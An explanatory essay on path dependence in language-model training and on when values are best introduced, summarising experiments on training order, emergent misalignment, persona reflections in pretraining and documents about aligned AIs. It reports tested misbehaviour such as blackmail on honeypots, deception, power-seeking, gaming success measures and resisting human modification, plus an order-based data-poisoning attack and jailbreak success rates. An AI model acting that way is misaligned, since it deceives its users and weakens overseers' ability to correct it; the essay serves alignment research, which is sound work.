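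Twenty steps on A, each closing a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, bring θ to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Twenty steps on B then reduce the distance to −1 from 1.88 to 0.23.

| Order of the forty steps | Final θ |
|---|---|
| Twenty on A, then twenty on B | −0.77 |
| Twenty on B, then twenty on A | +0.77 |
| Alternating, starting with A | −0.05 |

All three runs used the same data and number of updates. If θ represented a disposition, with honesty at 1 and dishonesty at −1, the order alone would have determined whether the model ended up honest or dishonest.

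### When the difference lasts

Suppose two runs continue from −0.77 and +0.77, each alternating between A and B. Each pair of steps reduces the gap between the runs by 19%, so it shrinks from 1.54 to 0.19 after ten pairs and to 0.02 after twenty. The combined loss has a single lowest point, at 0, and both runs approach it, though they settle near −0.05 because every pair ends with a step on B. The example therefore shows recency but no path dependence.

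The gap would last only if the combined loss had a different shape, such as one with two separate valleys. If the later training used the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², which is lowest at −1 and at 1, the run at −0.77 would move to −1 and the run at +0.77 would move to 1. More training on identical data would then widen the gap from 1.54 to 2.

The loss could also be flat in some direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the loss on later training data depends only on their sum. Every update then changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b keeps the value it had after the earlier training. Two models with different values of a − b can perform identically on the training data but respond differently to a new input for which a − b matters. This possibility matters especially for dispositions, because the training loss constrains a model least in unfamiliar situations.

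A gap can also remain because training stops too early. Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of a run, so a final phase of mixed training may not move the parameters far enough to close the gap.

### How path-dependent is real training?

Alignment researchers have argued for both high and low path dependence. Those who argue for high path dependence think small changes in training can produce models that behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations. One reason is that early features can crowd out later ones, because once a network has found a way to reduce its error on a task, little error remains to drive it towards a different solution. For instance, a model that first learned to please its users might gain little from learning to be honest on examples where both give the same answer.

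One view is that order matters little because the data and the architecture largely determine the result. A network with billions of parameters has so many directions to move in that training can usually find a way from one solution to a better one. Networks also sometimes reorganise late in training, which could erase the effects of early training. In grokking, for example, a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones.

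Each view has good and bad implications for safety. If path dependence is high, a test halfway through training can predict the final model's behaviour, and an early correction can last. But two companies that train in nearly the same way may end up with models with different dispositions. If path dependence is low, those companies should get similar results, but an early test may reveal little about the finished model, and later training may undo early corrections.

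Supporters of the low view point out that researchers can usually replicate each other's training results. They also cite induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, which form at about the same point in training across model sizes. Supporters of the high view cite fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs whose results vary a lot with the seed. They also cite "ossification", in which pretraining leaves a network less able to learn from later data. Variation between seeds is imperfect evidence about order, because a seed often sets the initial parameters as well as the sequence of examples.

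Path dependence probably varies between training processes, so developers may be able to choose how much of it they have. It could be higher in reinforcement learning, where a model's early behaviour affects the data it learns from later. If two of a model's first ten attempts succeed and both happen to begin with an apology, the updates will make apologies more common. More of the later successes will then contain one, which strengthens the habit further. This feedback doesn't occur when the examples are fixed in advance.

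Low path dependence is also much harder to establish than high. One clear difference between two runs shows that the training path mattered, but to show that it didn't, researchers would have to compare the models on almost every kind of input. Models with similar skills may still differ in their values.

### A task in which order decided the outcome

The most striking effect of order comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. For example, 9,000 and 2,000 add up to 11,000, so the answer is 1,027. The training set had 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and the test used a million others.

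LeDoux compared four orderings of the same pairs, with the same initial parameters and settings. Training ran for 5,000 passes or until the network reached 99.5% on the test.

| Ordering | Arrangement of the examples | Test accuracy | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the first number; the same on every pass | 99.5% | 487 |
| Fixed random | One random shuffle, the same on every pass | 99.5% | 659 |
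| Random | A new shuffle for every pass | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Target | By the correct answer; the same on every pass | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would also score 0.01%. The network whose examples were reshuffled for each pass memorised its training set but didn't learn to add, although it had eight to ten times as many passes as the two networks that did. The network whose examples were sorted by answer didn't even memorise them.

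LeDoux explains this with the cross-term derived above. A step on batch A changes the gradient on the next batch, B, by −ηH_B g_A, which depends on the order of the batches. With a new shuffle each time, these changes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them add up to only about 100 times the size of one. If the sequence repeats, they can keep pointing the same way and add up to 10,000 times that size.

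The network trained with the stride ordering also learned something from the order itself. Networks can solve this kind of task by representing numbers as waves around a circle. Early in training, this network's strongest wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. Only the order of the examples contains information about the 99. The same frequency appeared with all six seeds LeDoux tried, even though each seed drew a different sample of pairs.

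LeDoux also estimates that order accounts for 83 to 89% of the gradient's size over a pass through the data, even with random shuffling. LeDoux compared the average gradient over an actual pass with the average over three reshuffled passes from the same starting point, and attributed to order the part that didn't align. This method counts any peculiarity of a single shuffle as an effect of order. A high figure therefore shows that individual passes differ a lot, but not that the order taught the network anything useful, a distinction LeDoux also makes.

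The fixed random ordering succeeded with all six seeds and the stride ordering with five. The two unsuccessful orderings had only one run each, so the 0.30% figure comes from a single run. However, earlier research had also found that networks trained with ordinary shuffling are slow to generalise on such tasks.

It is doubtful that anything similar happens with values. The fixed random order, which was not designed to teach anything, worked because the network went through the same sequence hundreds of times. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text about once and their fine-tuning examples a few times. The task is also unusually favourable because its circular structure means that almost any repeated sequence of numbers contains a pattern that helps to solve it. LeDoux acknowledges that a consistent order may not help in other domains, and there is no known reason why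 a random sequence of conversations should contain a pattern that helps a model become honest.

The advantage also shrank when the training data covered more of the task. In an earlier version with 97 in place of 9,973, the training set contained 26.5% of all possible pairs. In a one-seed comparison, fixed orders and ordinary shuffling both succeeded, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster. Order was decisive only when the data were too sparse for ordinary training to succeed. By the data-efficiency ratio, a fixed order could replace many examples in the sparse task but few in the dense one.

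For values, deliberate ordering may be the more plausible danger. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can degrade or manipulate a model by changing only the order of its training data. An auditor who read every example would find nothing wrong, because the examples themselves are unaltered.

### Curricula for language models

Researchers have studied order mostly as a way to improve skills. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reported that a curriculum, which presents easy examples before hard ones, can speed up learning and improve the result. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu and colleagues tested this with thousands of orderings. According to LeDoux's summary, curricula helped only marginally when the data were clean and training ran to completion. Most of the benefit came from letting the dataset grow during training rather than from the order. LeDoux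 objects that Wu and colleagues reshuffled the examples within each stage, which would cancel the effect of a fixed order. The objection is fair, but developers normally shuffle the same way.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) comes closer to how developers train language models. Elgaar and Amiri used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, and trained versions with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of varied text. The text came in pieces of 2,048 tokens, and only the order of the pieces changed. They compared a random order with three curricula, which sorted the pieces by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. For the largest model, they compared only the verb curriculum with the random order.

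One of their measures was the gradient noise scale,

B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²,

where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient from batch to batch. A high value means that the batches disagree about how to change the parameters. In models with up to 70 million parameters, the random order tended to produce noisier gradients than the curricula did. In models with up to 160 million, it also led to a late fault in the output layer, whose activity became concentrated in a few directions. The loss of these small models first improved and then worsened.

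At 410 million parameters, the differences were small, and the 1-billion model showed no sign of a lasting advantage from the curriculum. The problem seems to come from small models' limited capacity, which a good order can partly make up for. If so, the result is weak evidence about commercial models, which are far larger. Training length also mattered, since the orders gave similar results up to 60 billion tokens and the problem appeared only as training approached 300 billion.

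Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb curriculum in one small model. This removed the curriculum's late advantage in accuracy, so the direction of the sequence mattered, but the output layer still ended up much healthier than with a random order. Part of the gain in stability may therefore come from grouping similar texts together, regardless of which direction the sequence runs.

The curricula affected specific skills, sometimes negatively. At the end of training, the verb curriculum had improved accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, though there was no gain at 410 million parameters. The frequency curriculum lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. A developer who looked only at average performance could miss changes like these, and perhaps similar changes in dispositions.

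Sorting text by its words also sorts it by source, so the curricula did not isolate difficulty. Under the frequency curriculum, the models trained on more computer code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text at the end. All the models trained on the same pieces, so the experiment is a valid test of order, but it can't show which feature of the order was responsible for the results.

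Elgaar and Amiri also checked whether the order of examples changed how the models developed during training. They fitted a statistical model to 14 measurements of the networks' parameters over time, and it divided training into five phases. Models with 14 million parameters went through the same phases under every ordering and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. This is some evidence that the broad course of pretraining has low path dependence. But two models can go through the same phases and still differ in honesty, which none of the measurements covered.

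### Good and bad advice in turn

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of training examples affects a disposition. They started with 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, using either risky, safe, then risky answers or safe, risky, then safe answers. They trained a small set of added parameters and kept the original ones fixed. Every 25 updates, they asked the model the eight standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment and collected 50 answers to each.

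At first the results suggested strong path dependence. The bad advice made the model misaligned, but about 40 examples of good advice were enough to reverse this. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice, as if the good advice had made it resistant.

Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the experiment, the immunity disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. The rapid realignment was largely gone too. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The apparent lasting effect of the model's history was mostly an effect of answer length. Other reports that a few good examples can repair a model, including the repair of GPT-4o, would be worth checking for the same problem.

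The first two phases of the three-phase runs test order alone, because by then both runs have had the same good and bad examples. The full runs do not, because one contains two rounds of bad advice and the other only one. The model was aligned after bad then good advice and misaligned after good then bad advice. So the latest phase decided the outcome, as in the one-parameter example, and an initial round of good advice gave no reliable protection. Both results come from the original data, in which answers differed in length.

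Rao and colleagues also looked for internal signs of the change. Earlier work had found that the added parameters turn sharply in a new direction around the time a model becomes misaligned. They saw one such turn after about 200 updates in the first phase, but misalignment did not rise at that point, and the later phases showed no comparable turn. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier studies suggested. Their evidence is strongest for the claim that repair and relapse depend on superficial features of the data, and weaker against emergent misalignment itself, which they reproduced.

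### Helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders

In a second comparison, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, trained a version of Llama 3 in both orders on two traits that developers want at the same time, harmlessness and helpfulness. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

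They also developed a method, OrthAlign, to keep the later training from undoing the earlier. After the first round, it identifies the directions in which the parameter changes mattered most, then restricts the second round to directions that mattered little. In terms of the derivation above, the second round can move the parameters only in directions where the first round's loss is nearly flat.

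The harmless rate in the table is the percentage of safe answers to a set of harmful requests. The helpful win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model rated the answer more helpful than a reference answer.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO, harmless only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO, helpful only | 38.5 | 77.2 |
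| DPO, harmless then helpful | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| DPO, helpful then harmless | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OrthAlign, harmless then helpful | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| OrthAlign, helpful then harmless | 92.7 | 61.9 |

With OrthAlign, the order of training changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness came last, the model was about 5 points more harmless and 9 points less helpful. Lin and colleagues conclude that OrthAlign is robust to order because the average of the two scores is similar either way, at 79.6 and 77.3, but a developer who cared more about one trait than the other would not regard the two models as equivalent.

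Again, the main pattern was that each trait scored higher when its training came last. With ordinary DPO, training for helpfulness also undid much of the earlier harmlessness training, lowering harmlessness from 90.4% to 66.5%. OrthAlign largely prevented this drop. It also roughly halved the effect of order on harmlessness, from 8.5 points to 4.6, but barely changed the effect on helpfulness. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's main comparison gives a helpful win rate of 69.9 instead of 71.1 for the same OrthAlign setting.

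The method affected harmlessness more than the order did. Switching from DPO to OrthAlign raised harmlessness by about 18 to 22 points, while reversing the order changed it by less than 9. The order affected helpfulness far more than the method did.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues further trained the models from both orders on the same mixed data. Their results therefore show a strong recency effect, but not how much of it comes from path dependence.

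### What mixed training leaves behind

*Fresh in Memory* (2025), a study of facts, did include that step. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. Each stage covered different people, all under made-up names so that the model couldn't recognise them from pretraining. The researchers then asked the model about these people and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question.

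The model's activations differed according to when it had learned about each person. When the researchers averaged the activations for each training stage, the six averages fell along a single direction in training order. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, distinguished people in the first stage from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of its activations did not fully explain this.

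The researchers then trained the model for another 30 passes on all six sets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. Most of the decline came in the first few passes, after which accuracy hardly changed. The probe did no better than chance on a model trained on mixed data from the start, so the trace must have come from the original sequence.

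In the one-parameter example, continued mixing would have closed the gap completely. Here, part of the gap seems to lie in a direction where the loss is flat, so training doesn't remove it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest the same explanation. The result is a clear but modest case of path dependence inside a model.

The trace reflects the amount of training as well as its order. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set's average moved to the most recent end of the line, and some of the other stages swapped places. Giving one stage 15 passes instead of five also moved its average further toward the recent end. A version with one pass through five times as many distinct examples gave similar results, so repetition was not essential.

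Further training can make a model's behaviour depend on a trace in its activations, even though the trace does not affect behaviour by itself. After some additional fine-tuning, the model could identify with about 80% accuracy the stage in which it had learned about a person, even for people the fine-tuning questions had not covered. If a developer trained a model on bad advice about some topics and later on good advice about others, a similar trace might separate the two groups of topics, and later training could make the model behave differently on each. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only facts, so it remains unknown whether dispositions leave such traces.

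## Does it matter at which stage of training values are introduced?

The model retained a lasting trace of the order in which it was trained on the six sets of questions about famous people, although all six belonged to the same stage of training. The main stages differ much more from one another, because pretraining covers far more text and subjects than post-training. If lessons from pretraining last longer or generalize more widely, developers should teach values there, even though it is the most expensive stage to repeat. Otherwise, they can leave pretraining unchanged and correct the finished model.

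### The case for starting at the beginning

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual sequence, skills first and values afterwards, is a historical accident. Early language models were so weak that researchers cared mostly about making them more capable. When values became a concern, developers added a correction to the existing training process. That correction is easy to undo, as jailbreaks and the side effects of harmless fine-tuning show. Aydin and colleagues expect that a model that learned its values and knowledge together would be less able to use one without the other.

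One proposal is to rewrite the pretraining text so that one character experiences all of it. The model would train on the character's account of reading *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. A biography of a scientist who falsified data would come with the character's thoughts about how one lie led to the next. The character would also take part in conversations, for example with a grandfather who explains forestry and, along the way, why people should look after forests. Definitions of honesty would come early in training, historical cases of corruption later, and hard dilemmas in medicine or journalism at the end.

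The proposal has drawbacks. A developer would have to choose the values before training starts, and the resulting model would be a less flexible base for other products. Aydin and colleagues reply that a model without deliberate values isn't neutral either, since it has absorbed whatever values its training text contained. The rewriting would also need an existing language model, whose own values they consider superficial. They think this is acceptable because such a model behaves well as long as nobody is attacking it.

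*Formal Raising* (2026) raises the further problem that the proposal leaves open how anyone could check the values a model has absorbed. This matters more if the central claim is right, because mistakes in lasting values would also last. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, but three of them later helped run one.

### Reflections inside the training text

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested a simpler version of the idea. They kept the documents as they were and added short comments by the character that the assistant was meant to become:

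1. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and the use of power.
2. They used a classifier to score about 500 million documents for harm, from 0 to 5. They selected every document that scored 3 or more and an equal amount of other text at random, which together came to about 10% of the documents.
3. For each selected document, a language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection on it in the light of the constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens and cite relevant articles by number.
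4. The researchers inserted the reflection at that point, after a special token that marks the assistant as the speaker.
5. They pretrained a model to predict both the document and the reflection. When the model predicted the rest of the document, it could not see the reflection, so the document itself stayed the same.
6. They fine-tuned the model on 300,000 conversations in which the same character answers users.

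The reflections total 2.7 billion tokens, or about 0.55% of the training text. Many comment on harmless text. When a stronger model reviewed 975 documents that had received the highest harm score, it judged 61% benign and confirmed only 2.7% as severe. The false alarms included source code and safety data sheets.

To test timing, the researchers trained an early and a late version. The early version trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. The late version first trained on the same documents without the reflections, then received all the reflections in the final phase of pretraining, when the step size shrinks to zero. In this phase, it was given each annotated document again, but the loss counted only the reflection, so the two versions learned from exactly the same tokens.

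A third version got the reflections at both times. Two controls got no reflections, and for one of them, training also ignored the loss on harmful documents. All five versions then went through the same fine-tuning. The researchers ran the experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

### What the early start gained

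One test measured how well the models followed the constitution without seeing it. Each of its 678 scenarios offers four reasonable-sounding actions, only one of which is consistent with the constitution. The hard part consists of 217 questions that a small outside model usually got wrong.

Another test used dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The score is the percentage of dilemmas in which the model prefers the risky action, such as hiding the results. The table shows the early version's lead in percentage points.

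| Test | Compared with | 1.7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | Late reflections | 4 | 19 |
| Risky choices in dilemmas | No reflections | 2 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions | Late reflections | 7 | 14 |
| Hard constitution questions | No reflections | 6 | 18 |

At the larger size, late reflections did not improve results on the dilemmas, and the late version did about a point worse than the model without reflections. Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of an early start grows with the amount of pretraining. On the dilemmas, the effect looks more like one that was absent at the smaller size and appeared at the larger one, since all five small models made risky choices between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time. The small models were also close to guessing on the full constitution test, where chance is 25%. The early version scored 37%, the late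 version 28% and the version without reflections 26%.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model had more parameters, more training text and five times as many annotated documents (51.4 million compared with 10 million), and the experiment can't show which of these increases produced the effect. Values may need to be introduced not only early but also in many documents.

The lead on the dilemmas was largest for deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and gaming a measure of success. But the model without reflections did best on dilemmas about one kind of risk, resisting modification by humans. This is weak evidence because it comes from one category in one experiment, but developers would want to rule out the possibility that firmer values make a model harder to correct.

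The early start also changed which values the larger models put first. The two versions with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest. The early-reflection ranking fits the constitution better, but with only 16 values to rank, no single version's agreement with the constitution differed significantly from chance.

Late reflections were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks. Every version with reflections resisted eight sets of attacks better than the controls did, and the late version did at least as well as the early one at both sizes. Minder and colleagues suspect a recency effect. The fine-tuning also taught refusals directly, so this resistance may have depended less on pretraining.

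All the results on values come from forced choices. When the researchers asked their models to answer with a letter, the models picked the option shown first about 95% of the time. So the researchers presented each constitution question with its options in four different orders and compared

score(option) = Σ log p(letter beside that option in order r), summed over r = 1, …, 4.

Every option appears once in each position, so any preference for a position cancels out. This gives a fair measure of which action a model favours when choosing from a list, though not of how it would behave in a honeypot evaluation.

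The labels that mark an action as risky were also unreliable. The researchers had them checked, found only 43% clearly correct, and kept only the dilemmas with correct labels. The five versions ranked in the same order when all the labels were used.

### Was the late version at a disadvantage?

Both versions learned from the same number of tokens, but the late version had more exposure to the annotated documents. It processed each one twice, the second time only as context for the reflection. Its final phase was also nearly three times as long, at about 73,000 updates compared with 25,000 for the early version, because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence. If exposure or the number of updates determined the outcome, the late version should have done better than the early one.

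Damage from the long final phase is unlikely to explain the late version's weakness. The large models that went through this phase did lose a little general ability, but the version with reflections at both times also went through it and kept its lead on values.

The shrinking step size is harder to dismiss. Most of the early reflections came while updates were large, whereas the late ones came as updates shrank to zero. Updates normally shrink near the end of pretraining, so this disadvantage is part of introducing values late in practice. A developer could raise the step size again, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

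The early version also learned each document and its reflection together, while the late version learned them separately. Minder and colleagues tried an early version of the small model that learned the reflections on harmful documents but not the documents themselves. It did little better on the constitution test than the model with no reflections. Some of the early version's advantage may therefore come from learning to react to a text while learning the text, rather than from doing so early in training.

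The researchers appear to have trained each version with only one seed. Their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. A 19-point gap is probably too large to be an accident of one run, but the four-point gap at the smaller size could easily be due to chance.

### The role of post-training

Just before fine-tuning, the early version of the larger model scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the version without reflections scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. After identical fine-tuning, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. On the dilemmas, the gap between them grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. Most of the early version's lead therefore appeared during fine-tuning, because pretraining had changed what the model learned from the same conversations.

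The conversations had to match the reflections. When Minder and colleagues used the same prompts with ordinary answers from other datasets, the early reflections no longer gave the model a clear extra benefit on the dilemmas. They call the missing step persona binding, in which fine-tuning connects the assistant with the character from pretraining. This fits the view that post-training selects a character the model has already learned.

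They also tested whether the assistant could use information that appeared only in its pretraining data. They removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and asked questions to which the article applied. Across five articles, the early version still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. The model without reflections never cited it, but nothing in its training indicated that the article existed. The result shows that knowledge carried over from pretraining, but not that a value did.

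The researchers then varied the number of safety examples from zero to 180,000 while keeping the total at 300,000 conversations. This made little difference to results on the dilemmas or the constitution test. The early versions stayed ahead throughout, so as measured by the data-efficiency ratio, no number of these examples within that range could replace the early reflections. However, the examples were about harmful requests, and conversations about the kinds of conflict in the dilemmas might have done more.

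Finally, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry-teaching examples unrelated to values. Every version did worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, though the early versions still scored higher than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks declined far more. In one test with plain harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections offered no clear protection.

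Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry training largely prevented both kinds of damage in all versions. This small number of examples, added at the right time, protected the models against jailbreaks better than anything the researchers had done in pretraining.

Another intervention affected refusals more than values. When the researchers deleted the direction in the models' internal activity most closely linked to refusing, the models lost much of their resistance to jailbreaks, especially those with reflections, but the early versions still scored best on both value tests.

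### Four schedules for safety data

Pretraining is long enough to have early and late parts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful pages in the training data to keep the facts but explain the dangers, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some models, they also scattered a special warning token through harmful text.

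One model trained with these changes from the start. Two others started on safe documents only, and the changes were added after 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth trained only on safe documents throughout.

The best starting time depended on how the researchers sampled text from the model. With ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones, starting after 20% or 60% of training usually gave the safest models. After further training on school mathematics, the model that had started at 20% was the safest. The model trained only on safe documents was the least safe before fine-tuning, so removing harmful material was not a good substitute for explaining it.

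The other method, SafeBeam, develops ten continuations at once and discards those with the highest predicted probability of leading to the warning token. It usually worked best when introduced at the beginning of training. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs long training to associate the warning token reliably with harmful text, while refusals may work better in a model that already processes language well. Against attacks optimised for each model, however, SafeBeam worked better when introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training.

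This experiment confounds the timing of altered data with its amount. The model given altered data from the beginning trained on it for all 600 billion tokens, while the model given it from the 60% point trained on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must also matter because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of altered data.

The reply rules out the idea that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they varied the amount of their quarantine documents. The reply is also weaker for SafeBeam, where the model with the most altered data usually did best. The reported variation in attack rates seems to come from sampling several answers from the same model, so the differences between starting times may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

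### Documents about AIs that behave well

Another experiment suggests a much larger role for late training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model behaves like the AIs it reads about. They wrote questions in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. For 2,671 of these questions, they generated thousands of news articles, research papers and stories about AIs that face similar choices and take the aligned option.

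The researchers pretrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. These documents made up about 1% of the text in both stages. Before post-training, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On 1,503 other questions, for which they had generated no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped much less, leaving the rate at 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

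The researchers then compared three schedules. One model trained on the documents throughout, for a total of about 5.5 billion tokens. Another trained on 500 million tokens of them, only in midtraining. A third trained on the same 500 million in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect the later they were introduced.

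After identical post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, and the model trained on them only in the short final stage chose it 15.2% of the time. Starting earlier and using eleven times as much synthetic text together lowered the rate by two percentage points, with one training run for each model. The first model was also trained on 500 million tokens of the documents in midtraining, so these late documents may account for part of its advantage over an ordinary model.

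A model that saw documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training was less misaligned after post-training than one that had never seen them. But adding these documents only near the end of training could make the finished model more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. If so, text that describes bad values isn't necessarily harmful early in training.

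It is not obvious why late documents worked so well here when late reflections did not help with the dilemmas in the experiment by Minder and colleagues. The tests may explain part of the difference, because the documents described AIs in situations much like those in the questions, whereas the reflections responded to ordinary web pages and did not cover the dilemmas. The results on questions without matching documents count against this explanation, but those questions still came from the same field and had the same form.

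The form of the text may also matter. The documents already describe what an AI chooses, so a model can apply them to itself directly. The reflections need fine-tuning to connect them with the assistant, and a brief late phase of training may not give the model a clear enough character for that to work. Each experiment used only one kind of text, so neither tested this.

### Anthropic's documents and stories

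In experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues introduced values after pretraining. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned them on a small set of ordinary conversations. With a large collection of documents that included many stories about admirable AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

In the stories, the narrator explains how an AI character thinks and feels as it sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm. The stories are not about blackmail, and many describe ordinary events such as a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories also made the collection larger, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the reduction was due to the fiction rather than the extra data. Kutasov and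 colleagues aren't sure that the characters' psychological health was what mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

They also found a gap that resembles the binding problem. After training on the documents, a model gave different answers to questions about what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained when the fine-tuning included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and also in Claude Opus 4.5.

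The researchers then tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- one with ordinary fine-tuning only
- one with the documents and the same fine-tuning
- one with the documents and fine-tuning on high-quality harmless responses
- one with the documents and fine-tuning on questions about the model's own values

All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The documents and the better fine-tuning data improved results on the constitution tests and the automated audit, and the improvement lasted through this training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents and reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects.

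This is better evidence of persistence than the chemistry test, because reinforcement learning is part of how developers train commercial models. But the researchers chose environments that were likely to reduce misbehaviour, so the rewards pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. They don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns rewards. The experiment shows that the effects of documents introduced after pretraining can last. It doesn't show whether introducing them earlier would have made the effects last better, because none of the four versions was trained on the documents during pretraining.

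### Is there a critical period?

Some lessons may have to come within a certain period, after which more training cannot fully make up for missing them. This is a stronger claim than "earlier is better." Biologists call such a period a critical period. Kittens that can't see through one eye in their first months may never see well with it. In 2019, Alessandro Achille and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers. Networks first trained on blurred pictures recovered fully if they were switched to sharp ones soon enough, but those switched late remained less accurate even after long training on sharp pictures.

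Language models may have a period early in training when they learn skills more readily. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained models from scratch and varied when they added computer code and in what proportion. They found that a larger share of code later did not make up for missing an early "plasticity window".

A team at the company DatologyAI reports a related effect in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). Developers who want a model for a specialised field usually take a general model and fine-tune it on their own data. The team instead mixed the specialised data into pretraining as well, using three collections of about 300 million tokens each, on music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. The models had a billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. If the specialised data make up 5% of the text, the number of passes through them is

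passes = pretraining tokens × share ÷ size of collection = 200 billion × 0.05 ÷ 300 million ≈ 33.

Both kinds of model then trained on the same collection until more passes stopped helping. The models with early exposure needed less pretraining to reach the same final result, by a factor of 1.75 for music, 1.56 for proofs and 1.40 for chemistry. They also lost less of their general knowledge. Since both kinds had the same number of distinct specialised examples and as many final passes as were useful, more repetition at the end did not replace repetition spread through pretraining.

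*The Finetuner's Fallacy* attributes this to the surrounding general text, which keeps the model from memorising the specialised data. A model trained only on music notation overfits after about five passes, but one trained on a little of it mixed with general text can go through it dozens of times without overfitting. The differences in final loss were small, however, between 0.8% and 2%. Small collections worked better when introduced later in pretraining, because an early start meant too many repetitions.

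If values behave like these skills, a developer with a few thousand stories about admirable AIs should not just repeat them from the start of pretraining. Minder and colleagues avoided such repetition by generating a separate reflection for each of 51.4 million documents, which few developers of small models could afford. Nobody has yet shown that a disposition has a critical period. To show this, researchers would have to give models introduced to the values late in training more and more examples, and find that they never catch up with models introduced to them early.

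### Can later training do the whole job?

The best argument for late training is that it has already achieved a lot without any change to pretraining. The ethical advice data nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores zero for misbehaviour on these tests after training that combined documents about the constitution, better fine-tuning data and more varied reinforcement learning. They add that this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

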